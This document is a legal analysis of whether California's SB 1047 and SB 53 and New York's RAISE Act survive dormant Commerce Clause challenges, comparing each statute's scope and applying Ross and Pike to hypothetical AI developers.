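# Commerce Clause arguments over California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

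## The three statutes and the dormant Commerce Clause

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state bills that set safety or transparency duties for companies that develop the most powerful AI models, often called frontier models. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A company that trains a frontier model usually offers the same model in every state at once, so one state's requirements can affect what customers get in the other forty-nine. Investors, industry groups and some legal scholars argue that such laws regulate conduct in other states, or burden interstate commerce more than the US Constitution allows. The bills' sponsors and supporters answer that a state may set terms for companies that do business there. The dispute is over the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit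 on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted.

### What the bills require

New York's governor signed one version of the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would soon replace it. Counting both versions, there are four texts: SB 1047 as it went to the governor, SB 53 as enacted, RAISE as passed in June 2025, and RAISE as amended in March 2026. They need to be distinguished because an objection that applies to one may not apply to another.

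SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the most demanding of the three. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also applied to any model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million.

Before training a covered model, a developer under SB 1047 would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and build the means to shut down the training run and every copy under its control. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could lead to a "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as cyberattacks on critical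 infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies that ran very large computing clusters, even if they never trained a model, would have had to collect identifying details from customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut those customers off.

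The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was intended to put the group's recommendations into law. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047 and relies mainly on transparency.

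The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and drops the cost test. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is also a large frontier developer, and most of the bill's duties apply to these developers. A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,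 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Large frontier developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models, by default every three months. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

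SB 53 lets a developer choose its own risk thresholds, and the state can punish it for hiding, misdescribing or ignoring them. The statute does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. The Attorney General can seek up to a million dollars per violation, but only from large frontier developers, so a smaller company that skips its transparency report breaks the law without facing that fine. The statute also protects employees who report dangers and lets them sue over retaliation.

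Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that he presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement. Its effective date is January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

New York's bill began much closer to SB 1047. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it, and Gounardes (2025) announced its passage by the State Senate in a statement dated June 12, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) placed its duties on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than 100 million dollars in total on computing for such models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than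 10²⁶ operations and cost more than 100 million dollars. A model trained to imitate a frontier model (a technique called distillation) also counted if the computing cost more than 5 million dollars.

Before deploying such a model, a large developer had to have a written safety protocol. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined in this text as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars of damage. Fines were up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. SB 1047 instead capped its main penalties at 10 and 30 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, which comes to about 10 and 30 million dollars for a model just above its 100-million-dollar threshold.

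Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on December 19, 2025, the date of the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Legislative leaders had already agreed to rewrite it through a "chapter amendment" in the next session, an arrangement New York governors often make before signing a bill. Hochul's stated reason was that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her first proposal replaced the whole text. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes a stalemate with legislators, who regained some of the bill's lost strength before she signed. She approved the amendments on March 27, 2026.

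The amended act, in the text printed by the New York State Senate (2026), copies SB 53's definitions almost word for word and also adopts its framework, transparency reports and ban on misleading statements. Where it differs from California's law, it mostly adds supervision. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, receives the reports and can write rules that add further reporting requirements. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with that office every two years, naming their main owners among other things, and must pay a share of the office's running costs. The amended text still prohibits them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have a current statement and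 have paid their share.

| | SB 1047, as sent to the governor | SB 53, as enacted | RAISE, as passed June 2025 | RAISE, as amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Passed August 2024, vetoed September 29, 2024 | Signed September 29, 2025, in force January 1, 2026 | Signed December 19, 2025, replaced before taking effect | Signed March 27, 2026, in force January 1, 2027 |
| Covered models | Over 10²⁶ operations and 100 million dollars; some fine-tuned versions | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and 100 million dollars; some distilled models | Over 10²⁶ operations |
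| Company threshold | None beyond the model's cost | Revenue over 500 million dollars for the heavier duties | Over 100 million dollars spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue over 500 million dollars for the heavier duties |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection | Safety protocol, test records, no deployment at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a framework, transparency reports, disclosure statement and fees |
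| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | 1 million dollars per violation | 10 million dollars, then 30 million | 1 million dollars, then 3 million; 1,000 dollars a day for a missing disclosure statement |
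| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements |

The release ban is probably the biggest difference among the four texts for the constitutional argument. Under SB 1047 or the June 2025 version of RAISE, a state attorney general could have sought a court order keeping a model off the market because the state thought it too dangerous. Under the two texts that survived, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the attorney general can fine a company over a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a broken promise. Each statute has its own wording on how closely a company must be tied to the state before the law applies to it.

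### A limit inferred from silence

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". The clause does not expressly limit the states, but courts have long read this grant of power as also forbidding certain state interference with interstate trade while Congress is silent. "Dormant" refers to that silence, which Congress can end at any time by passing a statute that displaces or permits the state law. The federal government has acted against state AI laws by other means, but a dormant Commerce Clause claim does not require any federal action.

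Lawyers challenge state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause using three tests. The discrimination test is the oldest and by far the most dangerous to a state. The U.S. Supreme Court's leading recent decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), places it at the "very core" of the doctrine. The test prohibits economic protectionism, meaning rules that help a state's own businesses by burdening their out-of-state competitors. States almost always lose when they defend such rules. They have wide freedom to pass laws that don't discriminate, and may even ban the sale of a product they judge harmful to their residents.

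Extraterritoriality means a state's regulation of conduct outside its borders. The extraterritoriality test grew out of three Supreme Court cases about the price of drinks. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), New York barred out-of-state dairy farmers from selling milk in the state for less than the minimum price it guaranteed its own farmers. In *Brown-Forman* (1986), New York required distillers to affirm that their prices in the state were no higher than their prices elsewhere. Connecticut imposed a similar rule on out-of-state beer merchants in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). The Court struck down all three laws, and its opinions discussed their "practical effect" on commerce outside the state. Challengers later treated that phrase as a general rule that a state law falls almost automatically if in practice it controls what happens elsewhere.

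The last test, Pike balancing, comes from a dispute over cantaloupes. Bruce Church, Inc. grew unusually high-quality cantaloupes near Parker, Arizona, on land it had spent more than $3 million clearing and irrigating. It had no packing sheds there, so it trucked the fruit 31 miles to its sheds in Blythe, California, and shipped it in boxes with a California packer's name on them. In 1968 the Arizona official in charge of fruit standards ordered the company to stop sending cantaloupes out of the state unless it first packed them in approved containers. To comply, the company would have had to build a packing plant in or near Parker for about $200,000. Building it would have taken many months, and a crop worth $700,000 was about to ripen.

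In *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company, and Justice Potter Stewart laid down the test that courts still use. A law that treats everyone evenhandedly, serves a legitimate local interest and affects interstate commerce only incidentally stands unless the burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative [supposed] local benefits". Arizona's benefit was small. The state wanted buyers to know that the company's high-quality fruit came from Arizona, which would improve the reputation of its other growers. Stewart assumed that this interest was legitimate, but he did not think it could justify making the company build and run a plant it did not need.

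Stewart was troubled less by the amount of money than by the kind of burden. The Court had always been suspicious of states that require a business to do work in-state that it could do more efficiently elsewhere, and in that respect *Pike* resembles the discrimination cases. Stewart also remarked that Arizona's rule was not a safety law, a field in which the Court had long recognized local regulation as proper. Defenders of an AI safety statute can cite that remark, though it does not establish how much weight a court should give a particular safety benefit.

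The company challenged only the order against it, not Arizona's packing law as a whole. This was an as-applied challenge, which disputes a law's use against a particular party or conduct. A facial challenge disputes a law in all or most of its applications and is usually harder to win.

### The pork case

*Ross* concerned Proposition 12, a California ballot measure that voters had approved. It forbids the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs, or from their immediate offspring, if the farmer kept the breeding pigs in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around. California imports almost all the pork it eats, so farms in other states bear most of the cost of compliance. The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued on behalf of their members. A district court dismissed the complaint, a federal appeals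 court agreed, and the Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to four on May 11, 2023. Because the case ended so early, no court heard evidence on what Proposition 12 would cost. The justices assumed the complaint's factual claims were true and asked whether they amounted to a violation.

The producers conceded that Proposition 12 puts the same burdens on farmers in California as on farmers elsewhere. Instead of alleging discrimination, they led with extraterritoriality and asked the Court to apply the "almost per se" rule that they drew from the milk, liquor and beer cases. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, found protectionism in each of those cases. New York had shielded its dairy farmers from cheaper milk. The liquor and beer laws had stripped out-of-state sellers of price advantages, or discouraged customers from crossing the border for a better deal. Gorsuch held that the remarks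 about practical effects in these cases applied to protectionist laws like these and did not make a rule for every law. A general rule would also have endangered many ordinary laws, because almost all state laws have indirect effects beyond the state's borders.

The Court split five to four on the result, but NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) stresses that all nine justices rejected the rule, including the four who would have let the producers' case continue. An argument that a state AI law is invalid simply because it changes how a company behaves nationwide therefore relies on a position that no justice accepted in 2023.

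The decision left territorial limits on state law in place. Gorsuch wrote that the Court did not mean to trivialize state boundaries, and that courts must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins. In a footnote he discussed *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which a plurality voted against an Illinois law on corporate takeovers that directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois, among people with no connection to the state. The pork producers had no similar complaint, because Proposition 12 covers only the pork that companies choose to sell in California. The footnote makes it important whether a statute has an in-state trigger, which is an event or link within the state, such as a sale, a deployment or doing business there, that makes the law apply. A statute with such a trigger resembles Proposition 12, while one that reaches people with no tie to the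 state begins to resemble the Illinois law.

The producers' fallback argument relied on *Pike*, and the Court split over it. A majority did join Gorsuch in the view that *Pike* is closer to the antidiscrimination rule than the producers supposed. In that view, a law's practical effects matter mainly because they can expose a protectionist purpose that its text hides, as the effects of Arizona's packing order did. The same majority acknowledged that the Court had left the "courtroom door open" to challenges to nondiscriminatory burdens, and that a few earlier decisions had struck down laws on that ground.

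Beyond this, no single opinion won five votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* separates two questions on which the justices divided differently: whether Proposition 12 substantially burdened interstate commerce, and whether, if it did, a court should weigh that burden.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
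| Is there an "almost per se" rule against laws that control commerce elsewhere? | None | All nine |
| Did the complaint plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Five: Barrett, Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Four: Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Can a court weigh economic burdens against benefits like Proposition 12's? | Six: Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Three: Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
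| Should the dismissal stand? | Five: Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett | Four: Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson |

Five justices thought the producers had alleged a serious enough burden, and six thought courts could do the weighing. The producers lost because only four justices held both views.

Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought the weighing impossible in this case because judges had no common measure for comparing economic costs with the moral and health interests of Californians. Gorsuch wrote that such choices belong to the people and their elected representatives. Sotomayor and Kagan disagreed, saying courts can compare economic burdens with noneconomic benefits. They voted against the producers because they saw no substantial burden to weigh.

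Their votes brought the total to four for that part of Gorsuch's opinion, which relied on *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978). In that case, the Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil producers and refiners from running retail gas stations in the state. The companies could sell off part of their business or leave Maryland's retail market. Gorsuch reasoned that pork producers had at least as much choice. They could give all their pigs the space that California requires, split their operations so that only the pork bound for California met the standard, or stop selling in California. On this view, a law does not burden interstate commerce merely because it upsets some companies' preferred way of operating, since other firms can step in and supply the market.

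Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson, thought the complaint showed much more than that. He cited its estimates that production costs would rise by 9.2 percent and that the industry would have to spend between $290 million and $348 million in total. He thought the structure of the pork trade made the burden worse. Cuts from a single pig end up in many states, so according to the complaint even farmers with no wish to sell in California would have to comply to stay in the supply chain. That makes it hard to treat splitting one's operations as a real option. Roberts accepted that effects outside the state alone do not invalidate a law, but he saw no reason to exclude them from the *Pike* balancing. According to the Federalist Society's summary of his opinion, he would have sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the producers had stated a *Pike*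 claim, and he did not say that Proposition 12 should be struck down.

Future challengers will read Barrett's short opinion most closely. She agreed with Roberts that Proposition 12's costs were pervasive and would fall mainly outside California. She voted to uphold the dismissal only because she thought the law's benefits and burdens could not be compared. If a state defended a law by pointing to a benefit that a judge could compare with a cost in dollars, her reasoning would give her no ground to refuse to weigh the two, and the *Ross* line-up would have five votes for weighing them. *Ross* does not establish whether preventing an AI catastrophe is such a benefit.

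In a separate opinion that no other justice joined, Kavanaugh suggested that state economic regulation of this type might also conflict with the Import-Export Clause, the Privileges and Immunities Clause or the Full Faith and Credit Clause.

### Why discrimination plays so small a part

Critics of the AI bills rarely argue that they discriminate against out-of-state companies. Each bill sets its thresholds in operations, computing costs or revenue, which apply regardless of where a company has its offices. Discrimination would be especially hard to argue in California, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there and SB 53 applies directly to some of the state's most valuable businesses. Proposition 12 survived its Commerce Clause challenge even though it burdened an industry that California hardly has.

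New York is home to fewer frontier developers, and most of the companies that the RAISE Act regulates will be from elsewhere. Under the reasoning of *Exxon* and *Ross*, that is not discrimination so long as a New York company of the same size would face the same duties. The act's exemption for universities is more awkward. The June 2025 text exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, regardless of location. The amended act exempts such institutions "in New York state", together with Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state supports. A Massachusetts university that trained a model above the threshold, and had some link to New York, would have duties that a New York university doing the same research would not. The practical stakes look small while universities seldom train models on that scale, and the act's severability clause lets a court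 strike out one provision and leave the rest in force. But the amended exemption favors local institutions on the face of the statute, and the version that the legislature first passed did not.

Apart from that exception, challengers must rely on the two tests that the pork producers tried. For extraterritoriality, they must show that a statute directly regulates conduct with no real link to the state, since *Ross* rules out an attack based on nationwide side effects alone. Under *Pike*, they must show a substantial burden on interstate commerce before a court does any weighing, and then persuade the court that the burden is clearly excessive.

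## Which developers each statute covers

The RAISE Act is expressly limited to AI models with some connection to New York. Neither California bill has a similar provision for California. Senator Wiener nevertheless described SB 1047 as a law for developers that do business in California, and a prominent technology investor told him that the bill's text did not support that description. They were arguing about whether companies could escape the bill by leaving the state, which depends on whom the bill covered.

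### The argument over "doing business"

Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds start-ups, warned that SB 1047 would push AI development out of California. It argued in its opposition letter that "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written", which would give developers a strong incentive to move. Wiener (2024) called this false in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote on July 1 that the bill "applies to any developer doing business in California, regardless of where they're located", and that California's data privacy laws work the same way. To avoid the bill, a lab would have to stop doing business in what he called the fifth-largest economy in the world.

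Wiener had addressed the same letter to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in nearly 100 AI developers. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on August 2 (a16z, 2024). He wrote that the bill had no "nexus between its requirements and the state of California" and that nothing in it required a developer to do business in California, deal with Californians or interact with the state in any way. He concluded that developers could indeed avoid the bill by moving out of California.

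Ramaswamy was right about the wording. The July 3 version of SB 1047, which was current when he wrote, defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model". "Person" included individuals, companies, associations and any other nongovernmental group, with no mention of where they were based or did business.

Wiener amended much of the bill later that month but did not add an in-state trigger. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes a new "reasonable care" standard and a duty to publish safety protocols. The definition of a developer in the August 22 version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* differs from July's mainly by adding the cost of training to the amount of computing. The Legislature sent that definition to the governor. The duties for large computing clusters also lacked an in-state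 trigger. They applied to any "person that operates a computing cluster", which on its face included the operator of a data center in Ohio with no customers in California.

The enrolled text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the final version that both houses passed, has one substantive geographical limit. It defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". This narrows one of the bill's four kinds of critical harm, harm from cyberattacks on infrastructure, but not who counts as a developer. It would have excluded few models in practice, since a model that can attack a power grid in Nevada can probably attack one in California. Mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon counted as a critical harm wherever they happened.

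a16z was less accurate about companies that adapt someone else's model. Its letter claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Under the July text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer only if it reached the bill's computing threshold for fine-tuning. Copies with lighter changes were "covered model derivatives", and the duties concerning them fell on the developer. The firm did have a point that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the August amendments supplied one.

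### What the privacy law has that SB 1047 lacked

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 shows how legislation matching Wiener's description would have read. It regulates a for-profit company only if the company "does business in the State of California" and meets one of several tests of size or data use. It protects California residents. The act does not define doing business, so its coverage of some companies is arguable, but it plainly excludes a company with no business in the state.

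A separate exemption covers commercial conduct that takes place "wholly outside of California". To qualify, a company must have collected the personal information while the consumer was outside the state. No part of any sale may take place in California, and the company may not sell information collected while the consumer was in the state. For example, a hotel chain with hotels in Sacramento and Cleveland does business in California because of its Sacramento hotel. If a Californian stays in Cleveland and the chain collects her details there and sells them in Ohio, the exemption applies to that sale.

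The "does business" test determines which companies are covered, and the exemption then excludes some of their activity outside the state. SB 1047 had neither provision. If Wiener had added only the test, a Texas company that sold accounting software in Sacramento would have had to follow California's rules for an AI model that it trained and used entirely in Texas. His letter suggests that he would have accepted this result, because he wrote that a lab doing business in California "is covered if it creates a large model" above the cost threshold and did not make coverage depend on offering that model to Californians.

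a16z has not been consistent about what follows when a bill is silent on geography. In 2024 Ramaswamy invoked a presumption that state laws do not apply outside the state, and inferred that out-of-state developers would be free of SB 1047. A year later Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, discussed AB 1018, a California proposal on automated decisions that also had no scope clause. This time the inference ran the other way. They argued that a developer in Washington State could face liability under AB 1018 even if it never did business in California. The bills are different, but the reasoning in each case starts from the same kind of silence. If the presumption would have confined SB 1047 to California, it should do the same for AB 1018 unless something else in that bill displaces it.

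### What could confine SB 53 to California

SB 53 doesn't expressly require a developer to have a connection to California either. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the law's scope only by computing power and revenue. The revenue test doesn't create a link to California, because it applies regardless of where a company's customers are.

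Wiener wrote SB 53 after a16z had pointed out the same omission in SB 1047, and the Legislature knew how to fix it. The official digest of SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes an existing law that makes developers of generative AI disclose information about their training data when a system "is made publicly available to Californians for use". A similar phrase in SB 53 would have settled most of the questions below.

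Without one, a court would probably apply the presumption that a16z cited in 2024. California courts presume that the Legislature did not mean a statute to govern events outside the state, unless the statute's wording, purpose, subject matter or history shows that it did. Because this rule concerns the meaning of state law, a judge can use it to read SB 53 narrowly without deciding whether a broader reading would violate the US Constitution.

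a16z relied on two cases about employment. In *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's workers' compensation law to an injury in Alaska. In *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020), an appeals court held that California labor law did not cover a nonresident's work in other states, even though the employee periodically worked in California. A third case, *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp.* (2011), is closer to the situation of an AI company, because the employer had its headquarters in California and the disputed work was spread over several states. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime rules covered full days that nonresident instructors worked in California. It would not extend the state's unfair competition law to unpaid overtime for their work elsewhere, even though Oracle had made the underlying decision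 about their pay mainly in California.

*Sullivan* suggests that the location of a company's headquarters matters less than where it did, or failed to do, the thing that the statute regulates. SB 53 regulates several things, so the presumption may give a different answer for each duty:

- A developer owes a transparency report when it releases a new model. If it offers the model to customers in California, at least part of the release happens there, and the presumption gives it little help.
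- A large frontier developer's published framework covers the whole company. Some of the practices in it will take place in other states, but California can argue that the developer is making promises to Californians about a product it offers them.
- The regular summaries of risks from internal use are harder for California to defend when the developer uses its model only in another state. Neither the use nor the assessment then takes place in California.
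- The California Legislature placed the whistleblower protections in the state's Labor Code. *McPherson* suggests that they protect people for work they do in California and stop short of a colleague in Texas.

California could answer that SB 53 displaces the presumption. A catastrophe caused by a model trained in Texas could kill people in Los Angeles, so a law that ignored out-of-state training would protect Californians poorly. The Legislature found in the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", without singling out developers in California. The state could also argue that the Legislature deliberately omitted the phrase "to Californians". Under SB 1047, it could have made a further argument of this kind by citing the bill's instruction that courts construe it liberally to achieve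 its purposes.

These arguments are reasonable but probably not enough for the hardest cases. Almost any safety law would protect residents better if it applied everywhere, so the presumption would mean very little if that alone could overcome it. The omission of a phrase from another AI law is also weak evidence that legislators wanted to govern companies with no connection to the state. They may have assumed, as Wiener did in 2024, that the law already applied only to companies doing business in California.

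Personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant, sets a different limit. California's Attorney General can sue a company in a California court only if the company is at home in the state or has dealings there that relate to the claim. This rule partly has the same effect as Wiener's "doing business" test, since a lab that sells its model to thousands of Californians would have little basis to object to being sued there over that model. But jurisdiction limits where the Attorney General can sue, not what SB 53 requires, so a compliance officer in Austin who reads only the statute will still find that her company is a frontier developer.

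SB 53's procedure for revisiting its definitions seems unlikely to fix this. The Department of Technology must review each year whether the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" need updating, but Latham & Watkins describe the purpose as keeping up with technology, scientific literature and accepted standards, and do not mention geography.

### New York's scope clause

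The June 2025 bill limited the RAISE Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...", according to the text of section 1424 of the General Business Law reproduced in the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1424* (2026).

The March 2026 amendments repealed Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which contained the act, and replaced it with a new article. The scope provision moved to section 1425, as the list of sections in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) shows. The governor's negotiators rewrote the thresholds, duties and penalties but did not change the substance of this provision. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a guide from the insurance and risk publisher IRMI, gives the same three verbs and the same "in whole or in part"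 for the amended act. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) does the same more briefly.

The clause requires a connection to New York, but a small one is enough. It applies to the model, whereas the privacy act's test applies to the company. A lab with an office, a bank account and a thousand customers in Manhattan is outside the RAISE Act with respect to a model that nobody develops, deploys or runs in New York. A lab with no presence in the state can still be covered if someone deploys or runs its model there. Any one of the three verbs is sufficient, and "in part" makes each of them easy to satisfy. A few researchers working on a model from a New York office would probably be enough to show that the developer built it partly in the state.

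The clause also leaves open who must do the deploying. Perault and Ramaswamy pointed out that the act could therefore reach a company that trains a base model, on which other companies build, even if it did all its training outside New York and never signed a contract with anyone in the state. If a downstream deployer (a company that offers a service built on another company's model) brought the model into New York, the act's duties would fall on the base model's developer, not the deployer.

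Perault and Ramaswamy based this reading on the word "deployed". A developer could reply that the act applies only if it deploys the model in New York itself. That reply is harder to make about the word "operating", because if a hospital in Buffalo runs a copy of the model on its own computers, the model is operating in New York no matter who put it there. The statute therefore supports the objection better than Perault and Ramaswamy showed.

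They went too far, though, in concluding that "every open source AI model developer would be compelled to comply". The scope clause adds a condition to the thresholds. Under the June 2025 bill, a company had no duties until it passed the spending threshold, and few developers of freely available models have done that. A coalition letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objected that the bill would regulate developers nationwide, whatever their location or direct business ties to New York. That is fair about location and *direct* ties, but it leaves out the requirement that the model itself have a link to the state.

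The amended act's rule on disclosure statements has a second, narrower trigger. It applies when a large frontier developer itself develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. A company whose model reached New York only through other people's actions has a good argument that it needs no statement, even if the rest of the act applies to it. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) also requires the state's new AI office to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements, so from 2027 the public will be able to see which companies accept that this part of the act covers them.

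### Four invented developers

Four hypothetical companies show where these differences matter. Each has revenue above $500 million and has trained a model that passes every computing and cost threshold, and none is a university.

The first is a San Francisco lab that sells its model nationwide. The second is a Texas lab that trains only in Texas and sells access to customers in California and New York. The third is a Washington State lab that publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and has no contracts in New York or California. The fourth is another Texas lab, which does not release its model and uses it only for its own research in Texas.

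| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco lab, selling nationwide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Texas lab, selling in both states | Yes for releasing the model; doubtful for duties before training | Yes for releasing the model; doubtful for internal use in Texas | Yes | Yes |
| Washington open-weight developer | Yes on the wording alone; unclear under the presumption | Yes on the wording alone; unclear under the presumption | Yes, if anyone runs the model in New York | Yes, if anyone runs the model in New York; disclosure statement doubtful |
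| Texas lab, internal use only | Yes on the wording alone; probably not under the presumption | Yes on the wording alone; probably not under the presumption | No, unless someone works on or uses the model in New York | No, unless someone works on or uses the model in New York |

The San Francisco lab is clearly covered in California, even if it trains on computers in another state, because its staff plan the training, write the safety documents and release the model from California. The RAISE Act covers it because it sells to New Yorkers. It would fall outside both versions of that act if it blocked users in New York, had no staff there and kept other companies from offering its model there. Similar steps would not take it outside SB 53.

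New York's act clearly covers the Texas lab with customers in both states, but the reach of California's bills is less clear. Because the lab's model is deployed in New York, the act applies to the whole model, including safety testing done in Austin. The lab's sales in California give that state strong grounds to regulate the model's release. However, SB 1047 also imposed duties "before beginning to initially train a covered model", such as building the means to shut it down, when the lab might not yet have sold anything. On Wiener's reading, the lab would have owed those duties if it did any business in California. Under the presumption, a judge might have held that the bill did not reach training in Texas and applied only the rules on release. Moving from San Francisco to Austin could then have freed a lab from part of the bill, so Y Combinator's warning had more merit than Wiener thought,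 though less than a16z thought.

The Washington developer is most exposed to New York's RAISE Act, because it cannot control who downloads its model and somebody in New York almost certainly will. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that a license forbidding use in New York wouldn't help, because users could easily get around it and the model would still be running in the state. Several of the act's duties arise before or at release, when nobody in New York has the model yet, so in practice a developer of a popular open-weight model would have to assume from the start that the act will apply.

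California's position on the same developer is less certain. SB 1047 would have regulated making a covered model available for "foreseeably public" use, and publishing the weights plainly does that. SB 53 likewise treats making a model available to others for use or copying as deployment. Neither bill settles whether the relevant act happens in Washington, where the developer uploads the files, or in California, where someone downloads them. The developer could also contest personal jurisdiction, since courts have generally required more than a website that people in the state can open. This objection would be weaker if the developer promoted the model to Californian companies or earned money by providing them with support.

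The California texts differ most from their likely effect in the case of the Texas lab that uses its models only internally. a16z complained in 2024 that SB 1047 would regulate developers "even if they never commercialize or sell their AI model publicly", and the August amendments strengthened that complaint. The July version prohibited using an unreasonably dangerous model "commercially or publicly", while the enrolled bill prohibited using one for nearly anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban would cover a company's private research. SB 53 has no such prohibition, but it requires large frontier developers to report on the risks of internal use, so never releasing a model wouldn't put the lab outside its wording. Only the presumption or the limits on a California court's jurisdiction would be likely to stop California's Attorney General from acting against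 the lab.

The text of New York's clause excludes this lab as long as all of its activity stays in Texas, so a court wouldn't need to narrow the statute. If one researcher moved to Brooklyn and kept using the model from home, the lab might be covered, because the model would arguably be operating "in part" in New York. If she also helped train the next version, the lab would be developing that model partly in New York too.

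## Do the statutes regulate conduct in other states?

A court could read SB 53 narrowly enough to exclude the Texas lab that uses its model only in-house. If it did not, the lab could raise the constitutional objection that California was directly regulating its work in Texas. The pork producers in *Ross* lacked that objection, since they complained only about the side effects of a California sales rule on farms in other states.

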